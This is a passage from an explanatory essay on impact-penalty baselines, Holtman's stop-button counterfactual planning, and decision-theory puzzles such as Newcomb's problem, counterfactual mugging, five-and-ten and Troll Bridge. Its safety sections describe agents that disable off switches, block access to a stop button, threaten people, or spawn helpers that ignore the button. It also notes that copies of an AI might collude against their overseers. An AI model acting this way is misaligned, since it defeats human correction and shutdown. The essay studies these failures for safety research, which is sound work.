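Here d measures how different the two states are, and β determines how much the difference matters. As with harm, the result depends heavily on the baseline.

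The simplest baseline is the starting state. But the world changes even if the agent does nothing. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call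 offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one. After the rescue, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Rescues the vase |
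| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase |

These results are for the version of relative reachability that also counts how long it takes to reach a state. Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. If relative reachability counts only states that the agent can never reach again, the agent does not offset even with the inaction baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

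### Delayed effects and doing nothing

A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare what follows.

However, some offsetting is useful. Suppose the operator turns off backups before a restart and is penalised for the data this puts at risk. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the backups off, so the operator is not penalised further for leaving them off and may be penalised for turning them back on. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) discusses the difficulty of getting all the desirable properties from one baseline.

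Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent measured against that outcome would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but note that such a default is hard to define for every task.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They choose a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. If Q_i(s, x) is the most reward of type i that the agent can expect after doing x in state s, then

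penalty(s, x) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, x) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Five random reward functions were enough in their tests. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In one test, a variant that penalised only losses disabled the off switch, while the full method left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements.

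The off-switch test shows how large the error from ignoring delayed effects can be. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step it stays on, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before. If it disables the switch now, staying on is worth 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so staying on is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down. The one-step version of the method disabled the switch, and the full method avoided this by simulating several steps of inaction.

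Both teams used small grid worlds and gave their planning agents or baselines a perfect model of what inaction would lead to. In a less predictable world, designers also have to decide which random events to carry over to the baseline. If they simulate tonight's inaction with fresh randomness, the simulation will usually have no power cut. The operator would then be penalised for most real power cuts, although it caused none of them.

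### Planning as if the button did nothing

Designers can change the world an agent plans for instead of changing its reward. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, separates the learning world, in which the agent acts and collects data, from the planning world, a model it uses to work out what to do. Normally the planning world is the agent's best prediction of the real one. Holtman deliberately introduces one error: in the planning world, pressing the stop button doesn't stop the agent.

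At each step, the agent uses its data to update its predictions, finds the best policy in the planning world and performs that policy's next action in the real world. If someone presses the real button, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing from then on. The operator in the shutdown example would plan as if it were going to work all night. It would expect 10 from leaving the command alone and 9 from interfering, so it would not interfere.

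Compensation produced the same choice, and the two approaches are closely related. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that making an agent indifferent to an event is, in a certain sense, equivalent to making it act as if the event could not happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove one version of this for events whose probability the agent can't affect. If the agent gets the same reward whenever the event happens, whatever it has done, it can improve its results only when the event doesn't happen. The counterfactual oracle works this way, since it always gets zero reward when people read its answer.

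Holtman adds two automatic stops. One ends the agent's work after a fixed time, in case nobody can press the button. The other stops the agent if its expected utility in the planning world rises above a limit, which could mean that it is rapidly becoming more powerful. In a separate design, the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it never starts a project whose benefits would come later than that.

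The stop-button design guarantees that the agent has no direct incentive to protect itself from the button, but the agent may still have an indirect one. Suppose an agent rewarded for making paperclips could make more by threatening people until they help. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that threats work better when nobody can reach the button, and may block access first. It has no reason to try this if its overseers always reach the button first in the planning world. The agent could also damage the button by accident, through a prediction error or a random action it takes to learn. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, so a powerful agent needs several independent safeguards.

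The operator's false assumption that it will keep running after the button is pressed can also cause trouble. If the company is going to stop it at midnight, it may still begin a ten-minute upgrade at 11:55 and leave the server half-upgraded. It may also prefer helper programs that ignore the button, because under that assumption it would get more done if its helpers kept running too. To prevent this, the designers would also have to make the operator plan as if the button had no effect on the helpers.

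Holtman answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button stands in the way of its goal and remove the button. He replies that this confuses the planning world with the real one. The reward belongs to the planning world, and the real agent only carries out the actions that the planning produces. This seems right for an agent built to his specification. But the designers need a planning model they can edit, just as the indifference methods need a utility function they can edit. Designers may have neither if the system learned both its goal and its way of planning from training.

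## Which part of the world changes when an agent supposes another act

Holtman's agent plans with a model that contains one deliberate error. But even an agent with an accurate model has to change something in it to consider an act it might not perform. Philosophers disagree about what to change, and in some cases the answer determines which act the agent should choose.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, compared two formulas for evaluating an act a. One weights the value V(o) of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act:

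Σ_o P(o | a) · V(o)

The other weights it by the probability of a counterfactual:

Σ_o P(if I did a, o would result) · V(o)

The first formula measures how good a sign the act is, and the second measures how well the act would achieve the agent's goals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Evidential decision theorists maximise the first, and causal decision theorists maximise the second. Stalnaker had already proposed the second formula in a 1972 letter to Lewis (Stalnaker 1980). The two formulas usually agree, because an act is normally a sign of good outcomes only if it helps to bring them about.

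### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

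If the agent values only money, the first formula gives

Opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

For the second formula, let q be the probability that the million is already in the box. The agent's act can't affect an earlier prediction, so q is the same for both options:

Opaque box only: 1,000,000q

Both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever q is.

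The second calculation holds the prediction fixed. But someone could say, "If I took only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." This is a backtracking counterfactual, and if the agent reads the second formula this way, it gets 990,000 and 11,000 again. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says that only ordinary counterfactuals persuade him, not backtracking ones. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the ordinary reading, but stipulating it doesn't explain why an agent should use it.

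In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jack, who can go to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it. Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend the limousine, because Jack already knows how much money he has. The example suggests that evidential and causal decision theory disagree only when the act would tell the agent something new.

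Newcomb's problem resembles the clinic where the physicians gave one treatment mostly to younger patients. In the records of past players, those who took one box won $979,000 more on average than those who took both. If an experimenter instead assigned choices at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, the people told to take both boxes would win $1,000 more on average than those told to take one. Causal decision theorists base their advice on the experiment. Their opponents reply that nobody is going to assign the agent's choice at random, and that people who take one box nearly always win the million. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the game rewards irrationality, and that people who took both boxes could rarely have won the million by choosing differently. Stalnaker adds that it is rational for someone who has taken both boxes to bet that the million isn't there.

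Some philosophers think evidential and causal decision theory agree once the agent knows itself well enough. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a craving for some harmless food. Eating the food is a sign of the illness, but someone who notices the craving already has that evidence, so eating reveals nothing more. Ellery Eells argued that in Newcomb's problem, too, an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires gains no further evidence from its choice, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. The argument fails if the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does.

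### Act, policy or function

Pearl's models don't settle the dispute, because someone still has to decide which variable to change. The online essay *Decision theory* describes three plausible ways an agent could use these models to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the options by adding mechanism variables to the graph. A mechanism variable represents the rule that determines an ordinary variable's value. For an agent's act, that rule is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy influences both the act and the prediction, which together determine the payoff.

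Let X be the act, Π the policy, V the payoff and o what the agent has observed. Three theories then calculate different things:

- **Evidential decision theory** uses E[V | X=x, o]. The act is evidence about the policy, and therefore about the prediction, so the agent takes one box.
- **Causal decision theory** uses E[V | do(X=x), o]. The intervention cuts the link between policy and act, so the prediction stays as it was and the agent takes both boxes.
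- **Functional decision theory**, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, uses E[V | do(Π=π)]. Changing the policy changes both the act and the prediction, so the agent takes one box.

Functional decision theory also interprets the intervention in an unusual way, as a change to the output of the function the agent computes. This matters when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two programs with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If we physically change one program's policy, the other program stays the same, so defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does. But if we suppose that the function they both compute had a different output, both programs change, so the agent is choosing between 3 and 1 and cooperates.

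MacDermott and colleagues also consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million there. (If it simply predicted the act, an agent could always prove it wrong by taking one box only when the million was missing.) An agent that sees the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice, so even evidential decision theory now recommends both boxes. The results for the three problems are:

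| What the agent does in its model | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act (evidential) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the act (causal) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Intervenes on its physical policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on the shared function (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

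In the transparent version, an agent that takes both boxes whenever it sees the million averages $11,000, because the million is rarely there. If it could commit in advance to taking one box when it sees the million, it would average $990,010. The last two methods in the table achieve this average without a commitment, because they evaluate whole policies and don't condition on what the agent has seen. MacDermott and colleagues call this lack of conditioning updatelessness.

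They note that these problems are more realistic for AI systems than for people, since someone can copy or inspect a program. Some safety proposals have AI systems police one another, in the hope that none will cooperate with the others against their overseers. Copies that reasoned about their shared function might cooperate anyway.

The methods also require different data. An agent using evidential decision theory can observe what happens to similar agents. An agent using causal decision theory can use an experiment that assigns acts at random, and one evaluating physical policies can use an experiment that assigns policies at random. But no one knows how to measure what would happen if a function had a different output, and MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for functional decision theory. They suggest conditioning on the policy instead, which gives the same answers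 as functional decision theory in all three problems and needs only observational data.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box can expect to find the million in it. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case where the agent knows it will get nothing for its money. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega will never return. Should the agent pay?

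Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying is worth −100. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists causal and evidential decision theory as refusing, since both take account of how the coin landed. An agent that chooses its policy without conditioning on the coin pays.

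The argument for paying is that an agent offered the deal before the toss would want to be the kind that pays. It might even sign a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing. Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the toss, but by paying it follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand. One commenter on the post compares this to a neighbour who, while you are out, spends $100 on your behalf on a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $10,000. If the ticket loses, it seems fair to pay him back. But you may also owe him something for his help, or want him to help you again, and neither reason applies to Omega.

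The argument against paying is that the agent gets nothing for its money. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, and no later event depends on whether it pays. It can agree that a binding promise to pay would have been worth making before the toss and still deny that it should act as though it had made one. Causal decision theorists can similarly say that in Newcomb's problem it may be rational to become disposed to take only one box, even though taking only one box is irrational.

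According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that people are more willing to pay if they imagine that Omega regularly makes such offers. But if the agent expects more offers and its reputation matters, even causal decision theory may recommend paying, so imagining repeated offers doesn't help settle the one-off case.

Another commenter raises a harder problem by adding a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet exactly one of the two, and the probability that it meets No-mega is p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

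The case for paying in Nesov's story depended on ignoring how the coin landed, which the agent had observed. Someone might reply that the agent can forget about No-mega because it has already met Omega, but that is also an observation. Anyone who defends paying therefore has to say which observations the agent may use when it evaluates its policy.

### If the laws and the past fix the act

Supposing a different act is harder to make sense of in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the distant past together fix everything an agent does. If the agent had acted differently, either the laws or the past would have been different.

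In Lewis's theory, if an agent had acted differently, the laws would have been different. The past stays the same until shortly before the act, when a small miracle occurs, an event that violates the actual laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can also think of an intervention in a causal model as a small miracle. Cian Dorr and others instead keep the laws and suppose that the whole past would have been different.

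Both approaches have trouble with bets and questions about the thing they change. Schwarz, drawing on work by Arif Ahmed, imagines that Jocasta believes in a particular set of deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether these laws hold, and she wants only to tell the truth. She answers "yes", which seems right. But on Lewis's theory, if she had said "no", a small miracle would have occurred. The laws would then have been false, so "no" would have been true.

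The problem gets worse if she has any doubt about the laws. Suppose she is 99% confident in them. If they hold, "yes" is true, but "no" would have been true as well. If they don't hold, only "no" is true. So "yes" has a 99% chance of being true, and "no" nearly 100%. A causal decision theorist who follows Lewis would therefore tell her to deny laws she is almost certain are true.

Dorr's approach avoids this but has a similar problem with the past. Suppose someone asks Jocasta whether a certain event took place long ago, and the event would not have taken place if she had said "no". Then "no" would have been true, so on Dorr's approach, if she has any doubt about the event, she should again give the answer she considers unlikely. Dorr can reply that people would rarely have evidence about such events. Schwarz answers that we can evaluate Jocasta's choice given her beliefs, whether or not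 she has evidence for them.

Ahmed concludes that such cases count against causal decision theory itself. In the abstract of *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), on PhilArchive, he claims that the theory can avoid the objection only through a change that implies incompatibilism, the view that free choice is impossible if determinism is true. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson defend the theory by arguing that only some counterfactuals are relevant to a decision.

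A causal model can give the right answer in both of Jocasta's cases. If it has variables for the laws and the past event, and her answer affects neither, then intervening on her answer leaves both unchanged. Had she answered "no", her answer would therefore have been false. But the model then describes a combination of laws, past and answer that the laws rule out.

Schwarz thinks that an agent can reasonably plan with such a model. He imagines designing a robot that chooses among basic commands, with a database that might record that one command usually raises its left arm, or presses the arm against a wall if one is in the way. The database contains nothing about what causes the robot to choose a command, so the robot never has to work out which law or past event would have been different if it had chosen differently. This also prevents it from reasoning like someone who hires a limousine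 in order to be rich. The robot would presumably take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because its database would not connect its choice with whatever the predictor had observed.

### Probabilities for one's own options

The first of Gibbard and Harper's formulas also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own acts, because

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

Isaac Levi objected that an agent can't assign probabilities to its own acts while it is still deciding between them. In his view, an agent deciding whether to take one box has no degree of belief about whether it will. He therefore rejected evidential decision theory, as well as James Joyce's version of causal decision theory, which allows such probabilities.

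Joyce replied that causal decision theory doesn't need an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts, but that an agent may do so. These probabilities are hard to measure in the usual way, by asking what bets the agent would accept. An agent that stands to win $2,000 if it takes both boxes has a new reason to take them, so the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it is in. This problem with the method doesn't show that the agent has no such beliefs.

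Joyce also argues that an agent who considers herself free need not base her beliefs about her own acts on earlier evidence, because her decision gives her a reason to expect the act. Even if she knows that people like her nearly always take both boxes, she can decide to take only one and become confident that she will.

If an agent is certain that it won't perform an act, P(a) is zero and the first formula is undefined for that act. The second formula doesn't divide by P(a), so it can still give a value, provided the agent can make sense of what would happen if it performed the act.

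## Supposing that a known program does something else

Suppose the AI operator can read its own program, which contains no randomness, and works out that the program returns "wait" on tonight's input. What would happen if the program returned "restart" instead?

The output of a deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact, like 7 × 8 = 56. Supposing that the program returns something else is like supposing that 7 × 8 = 57, and anything follows from that. If 56 = 57, then 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number shows that every number equals 0. The operator could therefore prove both that a restart would lead to no outages tonight and that it would lead to a thousand.

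A supposition of this kind is a logical counterfactual. Philosophers call any conditional whose first half is impossible a "counterpossible". Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that generally intelligent agents embedded in their environment need a decision theory that can handle counterpossibles.

Pearl's interventions avoid the contradiction because they change the operator's act and not its program. This is enough when the program affects the world only through that one act. But if an identical operator runs a second server on the same input, the intervention changes the first operator's act and leaves the second operator waiting, although two copies of a deterministic program cannot return different outputs for the same input. To keep their outputs the same, we have to suppose that the program itself returns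 something else.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of their own environment, uses a very easy decision to show what can go wrong. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, A, and the program U that pays it:

U = 5 if A = 5, and U = 10 if A = 10

The agent uses a formal system of arithmetic to search for a proof of some sentence of the form

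(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. One would expect it to take $10, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes $5.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □S mean "S is provable". For any sentence S,

if the system proves □S → S, then it proves S

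A reliable system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove. This is surprising because one might expect it to prove this for every sentence.

Now let S be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". The formal system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent will find a proof and take $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
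3. U will pay $5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
4. The agent will not take $10, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The problem arises in line 4. The arrow is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. "A = 10 → U = 0" is true only because the agent takes $5, and "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000" is true for the same reason. The counterfactual "if the agent had taken $10, it would have got nothing" is false, because U assigns $10 to that act. Everything the formal system has proved is true, but the agent is wrong to use a material conditional to predict what an act would bring about.

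Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10. *Embedded Agency* points out that people can have equally absurd beliefs about acts they won't perform. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief does her no harm because it is about the worse option.

The paper uses the problem to show how hard it is to specify what an agent should expect from an action it won't take, even when the agent knows everything about its environment. It doesn't predict that future AI systems will fail in this way.

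One simple solution is to consider a different program. If C is a program that always takes $10, the agent can prove that U would pay C $10, and no contradiction arises. But this is much the same as intervening on the agent's act. It ignores any copies of the agent, and someone must already have specified which part of the world is the agent.

### Acting against one's own predictions

Proof-based agents are attractive because they can account for copies of themselves without being told where the copies are. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and performs the first act it can prove leads to one of them. When it plays the cooperation game against an identical program, it can prove that cooperating will earn it 3, because any such proof has to account for the identical program.

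The agent can still go wrong when it evaluates other programs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always chooses Low from the options High, Medium and Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. The agent can prove that the program never chooses Medium. It can therefore prove that if the program chooses Medium, the result is worth 3, and may conclude that Medium is the program's best option.

Proof-based agents can use the chicken rule to protect themselves against spurious proofs about their own acts. Under this rule, if an agent proves that it won't perform some act, it performs that act immediately. As long as its formal system is consistent, the agent can then never prove that it won't take the $10, since such a proof would make it take the $10.

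This blocks the argument in the five-and-ten problem. The system can no longer infer that the agent takes $5, because it can't rule out that the chicken rule will make the agent take $10. To rule that out, it would have to prove its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) argues that the chicken rule is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for a class of simple agents in predictable environments.

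The rule is less reliable for an agent that can't derive every consequence of what it has proved. In a comment on *Decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant warns that such an agent might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take 5". Then the rule wouldn't apply, but the agent could still use the longer sentence to complete the spurious argument.

An agent that ignores proofs about its own act can also go wrong. Garrabrant imagines that the agent has a twin running the same program, and both get nothing unless they choose the same amount. If the agent takes $10 with probability p, it can prove that its expected payoff is 5 + 5p, because its twin makes the same choice. But by Löb's theorem it may also be able to prove that its twin takes $5, which makes the expected payoff 5 − 5p. If it takes $5 whenever its proofs conflict, both of them take $5. The agent ignored every proof about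 itself, but it got the same information from a proof about its twin.

Another approach is to trust short proofs over long ones. This works in the original problem, because the agent can quickly prove from the definition of U that taking $10 pays $10. But *Embedded Agency* notes that spurious proofs can also be short, and don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict. If we replace U with an equivalent but more complicated program, the shortest proof may be spurious.

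A more careful version accepts a consequence of a supposition only if deriving it takes a much shorter proof than refuting the supposition does. This would let the agent reason about an impossible act for a while before the contradiction appears. But Troll Bridge is a counterexample to this rule too.

### Uncertainty and exploration

Real agents can't work out everything that follows from what they know. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) notes that the dominant theories of rational choice assume they can. An agent with this limit may know its own program and still be unsure what the program will return. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives such an agent probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and improves those probabilities as more proofs come in.

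If the agent gives every act a probability above zero, it can calculate each act's expected utility by conditioning on that act, but the results may not be sensible. In *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects that if it took the right path, it would be insane and bad things would follow. That may be a correct inference about an agent that took the right path, but it is a bad reason for always going left.

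The agent can get better evidence by trying each act. In epsilon-exploration, it occasionally picks an act at random, in a way it can't predict. After taking the $10 a few times, it learns that this pays $10.

However, exploration shows what happens when an agent acts unpredictably. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. Stealing once at random might go unpunished, but nobody would hire an agent whose program made it steal routinely. Garrabrant comments that a true source of randomness essentially lets an agent use causal decision theory. Exploration therefore helps with the five-and-ten problem but not when others predict or copy the agent. It can also be dangerous, because a random act, such as switching the agent off, might be irreversible.

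### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the chicken rule and exploration can lead to another kind of bad argument. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, 0 if it doesn't cross, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll will do this if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as a fault in its logic.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent. The agent performs the act with the highest utility that it can prove, and stays put if there is a tie. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The formal system can reason as follows:

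1. Suppose T is provable, and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to a utility better than −10.
3. Together with T, this proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the system can also prove that it does cross, by running the agent's program.
4. The system is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if T is provable, T is true, and by Löb's theorem T is provable.

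The agent doesn't cross. That is understandable for an agent that relies only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But its reason seems wrong. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The agent also decides badly in a version with probabilities. Here it maximises expected utility, is certain of anything it can prove, and follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns zero probability to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. An agent that is 99.9% sure its logic is sound should expect about 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98 from crossing. But almost the same proof makes it certain that crossing would yield −10, so it stays put. It would do the same if the explosion took away only a millionth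 of a point.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can treat random crossings as dumb too. If the agent proves that crossing is bad, it will cross only when it is exploring or its logic is faulty, and the troll will blow up the bridge in both cases. The post reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and never cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards avoids this problem if it starts out confident enough to cross, because it never looks for proofs.

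One commenter finds the agent's reasoning sane: "Suppose I cross. I must have proven it's a good idea." A consistent system can't prove that, the commenter argues, so the agent's logic must be faulty and it shouldn't cross. The reply is that an agent should work out what an act would lead to before deciding that only a faulty agent would perform it. A chess player who dismissed a move by assuming that only a bad player would make it and then go on to lose might never discover that it was the best move.

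I think the reply is right about how to evaluate acts, but it doesn't explain how to keep a valid proof out of the evaluation. An agent may be able to block the argument by letting its beliefs follow its proofs only loosely, but then making its beliefs more accurate could make its decisions worse.

### Deciding what counts as the same function

Functional decision theory doesn't search for proofs, but it needs a graph that shows which other programs' outputs change along with the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has specified how to draw such a graph. The other program may be written in a different language, or someone may have disguised it. It may copy the agent's choice only 80% of the time, or rely on a rough model of the agent.

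A strict definition of "the same function" would count only programs with identical code, so adding a comment to one of two identical programs would make them different functions. A loose definition would count any two programs with the same outputs, but this can lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose the agent usually cooperates, and it meets a very simple program that always cooperates. If the agent treats the two as the same function, it will suppose that if it defected, the simple program would defect too, and it would get 1 instead of the 3 it gets by cooperating. In fact, the simple program would still cooperate, and the agent would get 4 by defecting.

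Soares and Fallenstein also ask which laws of logic would fail if a program returned something it doesn't return, and how this would affect other programs. For example, the operator's program may use the same addition routine as the company's billing software. If we suppose that the operator's program returned "restart", we presumably don't want that to change anyone's bill, but a graph needs a rule to prevent it.

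### Are all counterpossibles true?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about impossible suppositions in general. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate it with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with the traditional tools:

- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
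- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories count both sentences as true, because there is no possible world where the first half is true and the second half is false. This view is called vacuism. Timothy Williamson defends it because it keeps the logic of counterfactuals strong. But it seems hard to reconcile with how people use impossible suppositions, for instance in mathematical proofs by contradiction.

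Daniel Nolan, Francesco Berto and others hold that some counterpossibles are false, so the sentence about Hobbes and the children can be false while the one about surprise is true. Nolan's account adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and treats every possible world as closer to ours than any impossible one, so ordinary counterfactuals can keep their usual logic. Huang and Wen report that French has shown that every theorem of the vacuist's logic has a counterpart in the rival logic, under a translation that adds the condition "the supposition is possible". This weakens Williamson's objection that the rival view gives up too much.

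An agent that knows its program will return 5 can't use vacuism to choose, because vacuism makes both "if the program returned 10, I would get nothing" and "if the program returned 10, I would get $10" true. A vacuist could answer that the agent should instead suppose that its hardware delivered 10, which is possible because hardware can fail. But this supposition is about a physical act, and it again leaves the agent's copies unchanged.

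Huang and Wen divide impossible worlds into two kinds. Some break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50. We can reason normally about these worlds and conclude, for instance, that gold would still be a metal. In the other kind, logic can fail, and a sentence and its negation can both be true. Huang and Wen prove that their basic logic is sound, complete and decidable, which means that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether an inference is valid. In an extended version, every supposition must pick out at least one world, so no counterpossible is true merely because there are no worlds to check.

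It isn't obvious which kind of world the agent needs. In worlds where logic can fail, almost nothing follows from the supposition that the program returned 10, including how much U would pay. If classical logic still holds, then some fact about arithmetic or the program's code has to be different, since together these facts imply that the program returns 5. The logic doesn't determine which fact should change. In Huang and Wen's models, a selection function picks the relevant worlds for each supposition, and the modeller has to supply that function. Lewis had the same difficulty with similarity between possible worlds, but people have even fewer intuitions about which impossible worlds are most similar to ours.

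### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor argues that we don't need logical counterfactuals and proposes two alternatives. One is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Until the agent works out what it will do, several acts are possible as far as it knows. It can work out what would follow from each and choose the one with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows what it will do, the conditionals about its other options become trivially true, but it no longer needs them.

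The drawback is that the answer depends on how much someone has already worked out. An engineer who has run the operator's program can't use these conditionals to judge whether its choice was good. The agent may also learn too early what it will do, which brings back the five-and-ten problem and the need for something like the chicken rule.

Taylor's other alternative is to suppose that the agent would have had a different program. If an agent that sees that it has program A returns 5, then an agent that returned 10 in the same situation must have had, and seen, a different program. Its programmers would then have written something else, because something earlier would also have been different. This supposition involves no contradiction. It is a backtracking counterfactual, because it keeps the laws of logic and changes the past.

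Critics worry that this approach may change too much. Suppose the agent has learned from thousands of identical choices that one option always pays $10 and the other $5. A world in which its program takes the $5 option anyway may be strange in other ways. If that option pays $100 in many such worlds, the agent may decide to take it, although it pays $5 in the real world. Taylor answers that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises money but takes the smaller amount. She also says the theory isn't fully worked out.

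A more general argument is that we can justify counterfactuals only by using other counterfactuals. When we argue that one method of evaluating acts is better than another, we usually say that agents would do better if they used it, which is itself a counterfactual. Even testing a scientific theory seems to require us to say which results would have counted against it. If this argument is right, we can't derive the right method from purely factual premises. Some who accept it regard counterfactuals as a useful way of thinking that people evolved, and suggest studying how people use them.

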